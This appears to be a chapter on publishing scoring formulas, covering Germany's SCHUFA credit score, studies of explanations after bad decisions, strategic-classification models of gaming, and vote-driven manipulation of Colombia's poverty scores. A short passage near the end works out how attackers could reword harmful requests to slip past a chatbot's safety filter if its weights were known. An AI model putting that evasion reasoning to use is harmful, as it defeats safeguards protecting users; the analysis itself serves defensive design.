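Each criterion earns a number of points, and the sum is the score, which runs from 100 to 999. The criteria listed by Expatica, a website for people living abroad, include payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, the time she has spent at her current address, and her recent loans and applications. SCHUFA has a page on each criterion. The pages on payment defaults, the oldest credit card and the oldest bank contract give these values:

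| Criterion | Situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None on record | 264 |
| | Settled at least two years ago | 152 |
| | Settled one year ago | 135 |
| | Just settled | 100 |
| | Still open | No score |
| Oldest credit card | At least 15 years old | 81 |
| | Less than six months old | 0 |
| Oldest bank contract | At least 20 years old | 69 |
| | Less than three months old | 0 |

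These three criteria can contribute up to 414 points, which leaves 585 for the other nine.

Imagine a woman of 22 who has always paid her bills and who opened her first bank account with an overdraft, and got her first credit card, last month. On these criteria she gets

264 + 0 + 0 = 264

A man of 50 failed to pay a phone bill after several reminders but settled it a year ago. He has had the same credit card for 15 years and the same bank for 20, so he gets

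135 + 81 + 69 = 285

He is 21 points ahead of her, but the other nine criteria may reverse the order. The formula is compensatory, like the weighted sum in the chatbot filter, so a long history can make up for a missed payment.

The table also shows how the effect of a default shrinks over time. While the debt is open, SCHUFA gives no score and only tells companies that the default exists. Once the man pays, he gets 100 points for this criterion, 164 fewer than someone with a clean record. He regains 35 points after one year and another 17 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry three years after he paid, and he regains the remaining 112 points at once. If he wants a loan and the third anniversary is a month away, he would benefit from waiting. Citron and Pasquale complained that American borrowers could not make this kind of calculation.

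SCHUFA has published the weights behind its score, but each lender decides what score it requires, so an applicant can't tell from his points whether a particular bank will lend to him. According to Huertas, the bands into which SCHUFA groups scores, such as "excellent" and "good", correspond to lenders' risk categories, which gives the applicant a rough idea.

### Complaints about the new score

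In June 2026 Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) analysed complaints that people had brought to its members' advice centres between March and May. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) is based on cases that advisers wrote up because they were especially striking. The cases show what sorts of things people object to when they can see the points, but the federation warns that they do not show how common a problem is, either among people who seek advice or in the population.

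Many had lost a good rating without changing anything about their finances. One man had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts, and felt "harmed" by a score of 695. Another complained that the old system had raised his rating a day before the new one sharply lowered it.

A consumer's score can fall while her behaviour stays the same because SCHUFA changed the formula, just as moving a little weight between two detectors changed the filter's verdict on an identical message. She can calculate her new score from the published points, but the old formula was secret, so she cannot find out which part of it used to favour her. She cannot compare the two scores directly either, because the scales differ and an old score of 98.5 per cent does not become 985 points. An organisation that wants people to understand a change of formula would have to publish both versions.

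Huertas reports SCHUFA's own figures, according to which the switch left 83 per cent of consumers in the same band, moved 9 per cent to a higher one and moved 8 per cent to a lower one, most often from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million dropped a band and 6.1 million rose. Those who rose had little reason to visit an advice centre, so the complaints are compatible with SCHUFA's figures. Neither the complaints nor the figures show whether the people who dropped deserved to.

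Some of the complaints come from people who did not understand their score, some from people who understood it well enough but thought it unfair, and some from people who believed that SCHUFA had the wrong data about them. A published formula helps some of these people much more than others.

### Understanding the points

Most Germans knew little about the SCHUFA score when it changed. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports a survey by the comparison service Verivox in which only about one person in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses creditworthiness. On average, respondents were wrong about more than half of the survey's statements. For example, they tended to believe that a high income or savings would raise the score, though neither does. Most had never looked up their score.

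Fiedler's report appeared the day after the new score did, so the survey is a baseline and can't be used to judge the published points. Verivox could put the same questions to people who have since opened SCHUFA's free online account. If they did no better than the original respondents, that would suggest that publishing the formula had taught them little. Even if they did much better, somebody would have to check that they hadn't known more to begin with.

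People can get a public formula wrong even when it has only twelve criteria. Huertas's legal briefing for banks starts the scale at 0, while SCHUFA starts it at 100. His list of criteria also differs from the one in Expatica's guide for newcomers, and his omits the current address, a criterion several consumers complained about. Some customers are probably confused about the formula too.

One consumer told the advice centre in Saxony that people could not see which factors had changed their rating or how to improve it. He complained on 18 March, one day into the new system, and may not have found the points yet. A man in Bavaria had a stronger complaint, because he put specific questions to SCHUFA in the spring and received a general explanation that did not answer them. An organisation that publishes its formula still needs staff who can apply it to one person's file, and publication may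 well increase the number of people who ask.

### Accepting the formula

Other complainants had specific objections that more explanation would have done little to resolve. A consumer in Hamburg objected that having to keep a credit card for 15 years "only plays into the hands of the banks". He was right about the figure, as a card earns the full 81 points at 15 years. Another, in Baden-Württemberg, asked whether the score improved the longer he lived on credit. A third asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

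vzbv concludes that people do not see moving house, switching providers or avoiding credit as signs that someone will fail to pay. That is a finding about how the criteria look to complainants, and the criteria may still predict defaults. If people who have just moved miss more payments than people who have not, the address is informative, however odd it seems. A person could accept this and still think it wrong to mark her down for taking a job in another city, as with the lender that penalised marriage counselling.

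Settling the first question requires data on who defaulted. SCHUFA says that the new score predicts defaults with high accuracy and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this, but Huertas, who reports the claim, gives no figures. He warns that going from about 250 data points to twelve may make the score less precise and that lenders may need to supplement it. A useful test would rank the same people by the old score and by the new one, then compare how well each ranking separated those who later defaulted from those who did not. SCHUFA could do this with past records and publish the result for each age group.

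The suspicion of unfairness is strongest over age. A 22-year-old told the advice centre in Saxony that the score treated ordinary facts of life at his age as risks. He has a point on two of the criteria, where earning the full 150 points takes 15 and 20 years. SCHUFA replies that the new score rises more quickly when people pay reliably, which should help the young. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, the consumer advice centre thinks young people are only partly right to complain, and local banks also consider other factors when they assess a customer.

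Some critics reject the whole arrangement. In *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, a set of questions to the government from the party Die Linke, Willnat, Achelwilm and colleagues (2026) object that the score depends heavily on statistical assumptions and not only on what a person has done. They also ask whether private companies should have any say in who gets housing or energy. Publishing the points doesn't answer that question, though it makes the assumptions easier to challenge.

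Some of this dissatisfaction may be justified rather than damage done by disclosure. If the length of time people have held credit cards does little to predict who will pay, the man in Hamburg was right to lose confidence, and he could not have made his argument while the formula was secret. If it predicts payment well, he has lost confidence in a criterion that works. Without the default data, neither he nor anyone outside the company can tell which is true.

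### Pressure to please the score

Several people told advisers they felt forced to run their lives to suit the score. A Bavarian who regularly compares prices said he lost points for changing providers, and a consumer in North Rhine-Westphalia thought moving an account to avoid unnecessary fees should not count against anyone.

The published points show people how much switching banks could lower their score. Suppose a woman closes her only bank account after 20 years because another bank is cheaper. Data-protection rules can prevent SCHUFA from counting an ended contract indefinitely, so her oldest bank contract may now be a few weeks old, and she may lose up to 69 points. If she stays to keep the points, she goes on paying the higher fees without becoming any more likely to repay a loan. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

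The company has dealt better with a related complaint. Under the old model, someone who asked several banks about a loan could lose points for each enquiry and again for the contract. The new model counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, and counts an enquiry and the contract it leads to as a single event. But this does not fully answer consumers who object that they can't control how often companies enquire about them, because the change concerns only enquiries from their own loan shopping.

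One of SCHUFA's stated principles for the score is "influenceability", meaning that people should be able to improve their own result. Bambauer and Zarsky worried that people would change harmless habits to suit a formula, and these complaints suggest that some do, or at least feel they should. Keeping the formula secret would not remove that pressure, and the published table can relieve some of it by showing a customer that few points depend on a two-year-old account.

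### Correcting the data

Errors in the data are a separate problem, which a shorter formula should reduce. Rudin's calculation for COMPAS assumed that 1 per cent of entries were wrong at random. On the same assumption, 92 per cent of people would have at least one mistake in a score with 250 entries (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), and 11 per cent in a score with twelve (1 − 0.99¹²). The real improvement is smaller, because one criterion may draw on several records and each remaining mistake can take more points off a score. For example, if SCHUFA wrongly records that someone with a clean history has just settled a default, that person loses 164 points.

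She can challenge such an entry without knowing the weights. One way a company can justify reporting a default is to show that the customer did not dispute the debt and still had not paid after at least two written reminders. The company must have sent the first reminder at least four weeks before reporting the debt, and must have warned her, in that reminder or later, that it might report it. If she disputed the bill in time, she has grounds to have the entry removed. If she knows the weights, she can judge how much is at stake and whether it is worth hiring a lawyer.

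Since March she has also been able to view her data for free at any time, instead of being entitled to one free copy a year. Huertas says the data and scores in the account are updated at the start of each quarter, so a correction may take up to three months to appear there.

Some people who found something to correct did not get it changed. A man in Lower Saxony wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had no reply by 3 May. Another wanted to correct the age of his address, but SCHUFA offered to do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where it had got the date. A third asked for a review and was told only that his score was correct and could not be changed.

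These complaints are about how the company treats people who write to it, which publishing the points does little to change. They may also matter more to consumers than the formula does. Even if the score is completely reproducible, it will be wrong for a man whose file has the wrong moving date.

### Scores outside the published formula

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA offers banks a separate mortgage score alongside the published one. According to Hesse's summary of their findings, it has done so since summer 2025, and lenders request the mortgage score about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also buy data drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. The federation of consumer organisations and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained that people cannot follow these assessments the way they can follow the standard score.

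SCHUFA denies having broken a promise. It says it never announced a single score for everything, and that the new score is due to finish replacing six industry scores at the end of 2028. In March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that used those industry scores had switched. Until the others switch, a shop may still assess a customer with a secret score instead of the published one she can check.

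It is reasonable for a bank to want a special mortgage score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in a trade magazine that had welcomed the new formula, points out that a bank would be in trouble if it assessed a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 loan. It nevertheless accuses SCHUFA of damaging the trust it had only just begun to build. Three hundred requests a week, or about 15,600 a year, is very few for a company with files on 68 million people. But a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out, and the October 2026 judgments discussed in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* give borrowers no right to see the weights in advance.

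In a position paper, vzbv asks for a law requiring any company that rejects someone or offers her worse terms because of a score to tell her which score it used, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision. Without this information, she may add up her points under a formula that had nothing to do with her refusal.

### Explanations after bad news

The complaints come only from people who were unhappy enough to seek advice. Experiments can compare people who received the same kind of news but different amounts of explanation.

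In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested this on 103 students in an online course who graded one another's work. Students can be harsh or careless graders, so software adjusted the marks for each grader's bias and accuracy before calculating a final grade. Kizilcec randomly assigned the students to three levels of transparency. Some saw only the final grade. Others also read an explanation of how the software calculated it and why it adjusted the marks. The rest got that explanation and also saw the original marks their classmates had given them and how the software had adjusted each one.

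The level of transparency did not affect how much students trusted the system if they got roughly the grade they expected. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less if they saw only the grade. The explanation removed this loss of trust, but adding the original marks and adjustments brought it back.

This fits the German case fairly well. Most consumers stayed in the same band and may hardly care about the points, while the 8 per cent who dropped have a reason to check them one by one. A disappointed student who sees that one classmate gave him a much better mark has something specific to dispute, and so does a saver who learns that his credit card is too new. Kizilcec's result does not show that the extra detail was bad for students, because some of them may have been right to distrust their grades. The experiment was also small, with about 34 students at each level, only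 some of whom were disappointed.

A newer, larger study found a benefit from both kinds of explanation it tested. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes the research, which was done at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group received no explanation, another read how the AI worked, and the third read how it had reached its recommendation in their case.

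When people had an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 with no explanation to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, people were on average still inclined to appeal, and their emotional trust was below the middle of the scale.

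The researchers think that explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court treats them fairly. A sense of respect accounted for between 61 and 72 per cent of the link between explanation and trust. This may help explain why SCHUFA's formula failed to satisfy the people in vzbv's file. The study's participants received an explanation addressed to someone in their position, while the man in Lower Saxony had a public table of points and no reply to his letter. However, his score was real, and the participants may have been easier to placate because they only imagined losing a case.

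The fall in appeals is good only if the rulings are right. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of them wrongly, and an explanation cuts the share who appeal from 60 to 50 per cent, whether or not the ruling was right. Then 90 people avoid a hopeless appeal, but ten are left with a wrong ruling they would otherwise have challenged. That might be acceptable for parking fines, but it would be terrible for prison sentences.

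The Dublin study cannot show whether people with good grounds would still appeal, because it varied the explanation people received but not whether the ruling was correct. A general explanation of how the AI works would be the same whether the ruling was right or wrong, so it cannot help anyone recognise an error. By the test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, any trust it creates is unwarranted if that trust would survive a fall in the AI's accuracy. An explanation of the particular recommendation could be more useful if it names facts the person can check, but in the study it lowered the intention to appeal at least as much as the general one did.

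A court that introduced explanations could find out whom they discourage from appealing by tracking the share of appeals that succeed. In the example, 60 of the 600 appeals made without explanations have merit, or 10 per cent. If explanations discourage everyone equally, 50 of 500 appeals have merit, and the success rate stays at 10 per cent. If they discourage only people with hopeless cases, the rate rises to nearly 12 per cent, because all 60 sound appeals are still among the 510 that remain. SCHUFA could likewise count how many requests for correction reveal a real mistake, provided it answers them.

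## When knowing the weights makes a score easy to game

Whether people can manipulate a published score such as SCHUFA's depends largely on how much money or effort it takes to change each signal. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies this as a game with two moves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads it and may change his signals before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly based on his original signals, while Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much money or effort.

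One example comes from research showing that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact to select pupils, parents might soon buy lots of books that nobody read.

### The largest gain worth paying for

Suppose the school gives each child a score of

0.5 × exam mark + 0.3 × hundreds of books at home

and admits those who reach 4. A place is worth £5,000 to every family. Tutoring that raises the exam mark by one point costs £10,000, and a hundred second-hand books cost £1,000. A child with a mark of 5 and 300 books scores 3.4. Her parents could make up the missing 0.6 points with 200 more books, for £2,000. Tutoring would have to raise her mark by 1.2 points, which would cost £12,000, so they buy the books.

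To put this generally, let B be the value of passing, w_j the weight of signal j, and c_j the cost of changing that signal by one unit. Raising the score by g points takes g / w_j units of the signal and costs g × c_j / w_j. This is worth paying only if it comes to no more than B, which means that

g ≤ B × w_j / c_j

Spreading the money over several signals doesn't help, because every pound buys the most points on the signal with the highest w_j / c_j. The largest worthwhile gain is therefore

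B × the highest w_j / c_j

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove this for any number of signals. With money in thousands of pounds, the school's figures are

exam mark: 5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.25 points

books: 5 × 0.3 / 1 = 1.5 points

Families whose child has an honest score between 2.5 and 4 will buy just enough books to reach 4. The exam has the larger weight, but the books determine how far parents can raise the score. Readers therefore learn little from a list of weights about how easy a score is to game unless they also know how hard each signal is to change.

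### What it costs to resist

The school could cut the weight on books to 0.1, which would reduce the largest worthwhile gain to 5 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.5 points. But it would lose information, because the books helped to predict which children would do well.

Suppose 10,000 children apply. Their exam marks are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the number of books they have is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that the original score, before anyone games it, identifies exactly the 5,000 children who would do well. With the lower weight on books, a threshold of 3 would admit half of the applicants if nobody bought extra books.

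The school could also raise the threshold. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that raising it by the largest worthwhile gain, here 1.5 points, completely cancels the effect of gaming. Reaching 5.5 is then worthwhile for every family whose child has an honest score of at least 4, and for no other family.

| Published rule | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly refused | Spent on books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.3, threshold 4 | 2,917 | 0 | £7.1 million |
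| Weight 0.3, threshold 5.5 | 0 | 0 | £7.5 million |
| Weight 0.1, threshold 3 | 1,125 | 125 | £2.5 million |
| Weight 0.1, threshold 3.5 | 500 | 500 | £2.5 million |

Cutting the weight reduces the mistakes from 2,917 to 1,250. Even with the best threshold for the new weight, 1,000 mistakes remain, all because of the information the school gave up. The higher threshold avoids all mistakes, but 2,917 of the 5,000 deserving families have to buy books they don't want. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) is about this drawback of making rules stricter to withstand gaming.

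The higher threshold works so well only because every family in the example has the same costs and values a place equally. If one family would pay £10,000 for a place and another could justify only £2,000, the first can add 3 points to its child's score and the second 0.6. With the threshold at 5.5, the richer family's child gets in with an honest score of 2.5, while the poorer family's child fails with 4.8. Costs can also change once people start responding. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose decisions in one round affect people's costs of responding in the next, by an amount the firm cannot be sure of.

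If the lower weight led parents to stop buying books, the number of books would again be a good predictor, and the school would be tempted to put the weight back up to 0.3. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) discusses economic models in which an owner does better by committing to give a signal less weight than its predictive value justifies. Publishing the weights makes such a commitment easier to believe, since parents would notice a change.

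### Which changes do harm

Buying unread books is gaming, but tutoring is an improvement if the child learns something from it. In their 2019 article, Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure cannot seriously increase harmful gaming unless four conditions all hold:

1. The signals are only loosely tied to what the owner really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns signals that people can change.
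3. Changing those signals, one by one and in combination, is worth the cost.
4. The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

The school's books meet all four. By contrast, suppose airport police look for passengers who paid cash for a ticket on the day of travel. A drug smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but he may use cash to avoid leaving a record, and his suppliers may not give him two weeks' notice. If so, he could lose more than he gains by changing how he buys the ticket.

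The conditions also help identify what an owner can safely disclose. A parole score may predict whether a prisoner will be rearrested, rather than whether he will commit a violent crime, because there is too little data on violent crimes by released prisoners. Cofone and Strandburg point out that knowing this gives a prisoner nothing to manipulate. It does let the public object that an arrest is a poor substitute for a violent crime.

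They add that gaming a score sometimes improves the decision. If software has learned from biased hiring records to mark down applicants with certain names, an applicant who changes the name on her form is correcting the software's mistake.

Cofone and Strandburg are less convincing when they argue that gaming usually requires coordinated changes in many signals, which people will struggle to make if they know the signals but not the weights. That may be true of a complicated model, but in a weighted sum people can make up for a low value on one signal by raising another, so the school's applicants have nothing to coordinate. They also don't need the weights to choose a signal. Tutoring costs ten times as much as books, so books are the better purchase unless the exam has more than ten times their weight. Parents who knew only that the school counted both would probably choose correctly,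 though they would have to guess how many books to buy. Naming the signals and hiding the weights is therefore most useful when the signals cost about the same to change.

The school could try to encourage improvement instead of gaming by cutting the weight on books to below 0.05, so that tutoring gave more points per pound. But tutoring would still raise a score by at most 0.25, so only families very close to the threshold would pay for it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) similarly finds, in a more general model, that whether people improve or manipulate depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of each. Moving the threshold changes which people respond, but if improvement is expensive enough, everyone who responds will manipulate.

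An owner that expects real improvement can be less strict. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, with one signal, the best threshold is then between the original and the one that fully cancels gaming. However, they assume that a person who raises a signal becomes as likely to succeed as people who already had the higher value. This is plausible for coursework, but in the school example it would mean that receiving second-hand books makes a child more able.

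### When people have to guess the rule

How much an owner loses by publishing a rule depends on what people would do if it stayed secret. In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) divide the owner's loss from errors under a public rule by its loss under a secret one. In one of their examples, a professor writing a reference for a student exaggerates to help the student get the job, but not so much that she loses her credibility.

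Suppose that exaggeration varies as much from letter to letter as true ability does, and is unrelated to it. By their formula, a committee that sorts candidates into two groups then has a loss about 1.5 times as high when the rule is public as when it is secret. With four groups, the ratio is about 3.1, so publishing the rule does more harm when the committee makes finer distinctions. But the calculation assumes that everyone is truthful when the rule is secret, so the ratio can never fall below 1. That assumption doesn't fit the example very well, since professors exaggerate in references without having seen any committee's rule.

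People may also try to work out a secret rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the German credit score while it was still secret. They study an owner who designs a rule to withstand gaming, as the school did by raising its threshold to 5.5, but doesn't publish it. They call the increase in the error rate from keeping the rule secret, rather than publishing it, the "price of opacity".

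A small mistake about the threshold can make this harm very large. If all the families believe that the threshold is 5.4 when it is really 5.5, those who need more points will buy just enough books to reach 5.4, and those already between 5.4 and 5.5 will do nothing because they think they are safe. The school will then refuse 2,917 deserving children. Cautious parents might buy a few extra books, which would prevent many of these refusals but waste more money. If the families believe that the threshold is 5.6, the only deserving children who lose their places are the 200 with honest scores between 4 and 4.1, whose parents decide that the books would cost too much.

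Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must increase the error rate if it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the rule's error rate when public. They also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each simulated borrower tried to learn the rule from a sample of other people's results and then adjusted signals such as the use of a bank card. Secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when the samples were small, and by about four when each borrower had 4,096 examples.

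Secrecy hurt good borrowers in particular. With small samples, roughly half of them missed out on a loan they would have got under a public rule. One simulated borrower would have qualified with her existing record, but almost all of her contacts had been turned down, so she changed her record and lost the loan.

The study simulated the borrowers' responses and counted a borrower as "good" if Prosper's own risk score rated her well, whether or not she later repaid. The owner had also made its rule stricter because it expected people to know it. If few people bother to work out a secret rule, an owner can keep its original threshold and make fewer mistakes than with any published rule. Akyol and colleagues assume that nobody tries to game a secret rule, while Ghalme and colleagues assume that everyone does, which largely explains why they disagree about secrecy.

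An owner could also disclose only part of how the score works. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can sometimes help qualified people pass without enabling unqualified people to do the same.

### What people work on

The owner may gain from publishing the weights even if people then game one of the signals until it is useless. Wang and colleagues show how this can happen in hiring. In their example, a firm openly uses education, which makes applicants more productive, and secretly uses a signal that only correlates with talent, such as wearing glasses.

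Suppose 100 people apply, and 50 of them are talented. The firm pays each person it hires £10,000. A talented employee produces work worth £16,000, and one without talent produces nothing of value. Education adds £4,000 to the value of anyone's work. It costs talented people £6,000 and others £12,000. Forty of the talented applicants wear glasses, and so do ten of the others.

While the signal is secret, the firm hires the 50 people with glasses. The 40 talented ones produce £640,000, wages come to £500,000, and the firm gains £140,000. Talented applicants already have an 80 per cent chance of a job, so paying £6,000 for education isn't worthwhile for them.

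If the firm publishes its rule, every applicant wears glasses, and the firm can learn about applicants only from their education. Talented applicants now pay for education because it costs them £6,000, which is less than the wage. The others don't, because it would cost them £12,000, which is more than the wage. The firm hires the 50 talented people, who produce £20,000 each, and its gain rises to £500,000. The applicants do worse, because 50 of them get jobs whether or not the rule is published, but after publication those 50 also spend a total of £300,000 on education.

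Wang and colleagues find that the firm and the applicants usually disagree in this way about whether the firm should publish its rule. Both can gain from publication if education is moderately expensive and only slightly cheaper for talented people. If education cost talented people more than £10,000, nobody would pay for it. After publication the firm could not tell the applicants apart, and since an average applicant produces only £8,000, it would hire no one and lose its £140,000 gain. Publication helps the firm only if people have something useful to do instead of gaming and can afford to do it. The model also assumes that applicants cannot guess the secret signal, and secrecy protects very little if they can.

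*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives a reason for hiding weights. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks and knows better than his employer which one he finds easier. If the employer publishes fixed weights, the worker will concentrate on whichever task earns him more for his effort. If he doesn't know which task will count for more, and he dislikes risk, he will do some of both. A school inspector could use this by announcing that either maths or reading will count double this year, without revealing which.

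The uncertainty burdens the worker, so the employer needs a good reason to impose it. The method is most useful when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one of them. The worker knows what both tasks are, and both are worth doing, whereas in Wang and colleagues' model the firm hides a signal that nobody should be working on.

### Rules that keep changing

Owners often revise a rule as they learn from its results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an owner who judges people one at a time and can change the rule between decisions. If the current rule is secret, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, much as students study cut-off marks from previous years. A number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly they forget old rules. Secrecy can multiply the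 owner's mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the number of different starting records that people could turn into the same final record.

These figures describe the worst case, and an owner who starts with a fairly good rule may do much better. Everyone in the model also eventually finds out the old rules, so Shao and colleagues are in effect comparing publishing a rule at once with publishing it late. Their result doesn't show whether the IRS, which never publishes its audit formula, should start doing so.

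Choosing among several rules at random can work better when people see the chosen rule before they respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares this with a system in which people know only the odds of each rule being drawn, and the owner draws one after they respond. If people see the rule first, the owner can eventually make almost as few mistakes per decision as the best fixed rule would. If they see only the odds, no method can guarantee this. The random draw protects the owner from an adversary who chooses which people apply, and showing the rule makes each applicant's response easier to predict.

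### Applicants and attackers

Early research on spam filters often treated a filter's owner and the sender as players in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, the owner can never benefit from giving the sender information. Hardt and colleagues rejected this approach for college applicants because a good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits the student.

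The results that favour publication depend on this shared interest. Ghalme and colleagues count it as a mistake when a good borrower loses a loan by guessing the rule wrongly. But when someone who wants malicious software from a chatbot guesses wrongly and is blocked, the filter has worked as intended. Attackers also have no equivalent of the education in Wang and colleagues' model, which makes the people who get it more deserving. Neither result therefore gives an owner who faces only attackers much reason to publish its rule.

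The arithmetic is also much worse for the owner. Suppose that getting past the chatbot filter is worth 5 to an attacker, the wording of the message has a weight of 0.5, and changing that signal by one unit takes only 0.01 of effort on the same scale, because rewording is easy. The largest worthwhile gain is then 5 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 250 points. The score only runs from 0 to 1, so raising the threshold cannot help. To keep the gain down to 0.1 points, the owner would have to cut the weight to 0.0002, which amounts to dropping the signal.

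A better defence is to use signals that attackers cannot change without giving up what they want. For example, a spammer who wants to spread a link to malware defeats his purpose if he removes the link. The owner of a filter gives away very little by publishing a signal like this. Hardt and colleagues tested a method that accounts for what spammers lose by changing their messages, using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard method even when spammers did only a little gaming.

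Many systems deal with both applicants and attackers. If the owner of the chatbot filter published the weights, students could reword questions that the filter had wrongly flagged, and attackers could reword harmful requests to get past it. Which effect was larger would depend on how many people in each group did this and how well.

The owner seldom knows in advance what people want or what changes cost them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) deals with an owner who has to learn this from how people respond. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) allows for people whose biases lead them to respond badly to the weights. But the costs and biases in these models are assumptions, so field evidence from Colombia and Kenya is a better guide to what people do when they learn how a score works.

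## What happened when scoring rules became known

### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began to score families by how poor they were. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records from municipal interviews with about 18 million people between 1994 and 2003.

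The score was a sum of points, and Camacho and Conover reproduce the full table. A family got 7.73 points for brick walls and 2.02 for unpolished wood. It got 7.34 points if its highest earner had finished secondary school and 3.44 if she had stopped after primary school. Recording a brick house as unpolished wood and a secondary education as a primary one would lower the score by 9.6 points, enough to bring a family from 56 to below the threshold.

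The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program but left interviews and data entry to the municipalities. Some time after July 1997, it explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

If nobody cheats, about as many people should score just below 47 as just above it. For each year, Camacho and Conover estimated the share of people at each score on both sides of the threshold and measured how sharply the share dropped at 47. The results, in percentage points going by the scale of their charts, were:

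| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

Only the drops from 1998 onwards are statistically significant. They are also large, since spreading people evenly over the scale would put only about 1 per cent at each score.

Camacho and Conover checked whether the bunching had an innocent explanation. They applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain by answering falsely, and found no drop at 47. The 1999 recession is therefore unlikely to have caused the bunching. The formula itself did not cause it either, because the scores from the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers do not cluster below the threshold.

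### Who changed the scores

Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers and mostly got the same results, so most of the cheats had falsified the answers rather than just entering a lower score. They then searched for families whose answers were almost identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. The most suspicious groups contained about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent were below the threshold, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997.

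One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk handled every file.

Applicants could also cheat, and there were stories of people hiding belongings or borrowing children for the interview. But interviewers could see what the walls were made of, and families had to show identity cards or birth certificates. An official in charge of the data could have arranged 45,000 matching files, which no applicant could have done.

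Officials also had an electoral motive, because families wanted health insurance and a mayor who helped them get it could hope for their votes. Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another post later. Camacho and Conover reasoned that extra votes matter most in a close race, so they compared the bunching in each municipality across the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003. They measured closeness by the winner's lead in the previous election, because cheating could have affected the lead in the current one.

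In the six months before an election, a one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with about 0.18 standard deviations more bunching. This link did not appear in the preceding six months or in the same months of the previous year. This timing fits the idea that officials were buying votes. The main comparison has only 132 observations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Bunching was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers to monitor officials.

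Politicians had exploited the programme even before they knew the formula. In its early years many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before elections. As people learned that they needed a low score, false answers became more useful for winning votes and interviews less so. Public understanding of the threshold was growing at about the same time as officials received the formula, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. There is also no comparison group of municipalities that never received the formula. Still, a slow spread of public awareness would not easily explain such a sudden change in 1998.

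The officials already had the program that calculated the scores, so they could have tried different answers until they found a combination that worked. Apparently few did before 1998. That counts against the argument that secrecy is pointless whenever people can probe a system, since some people will cheat when they have instructions but won't work out the rule themselves.

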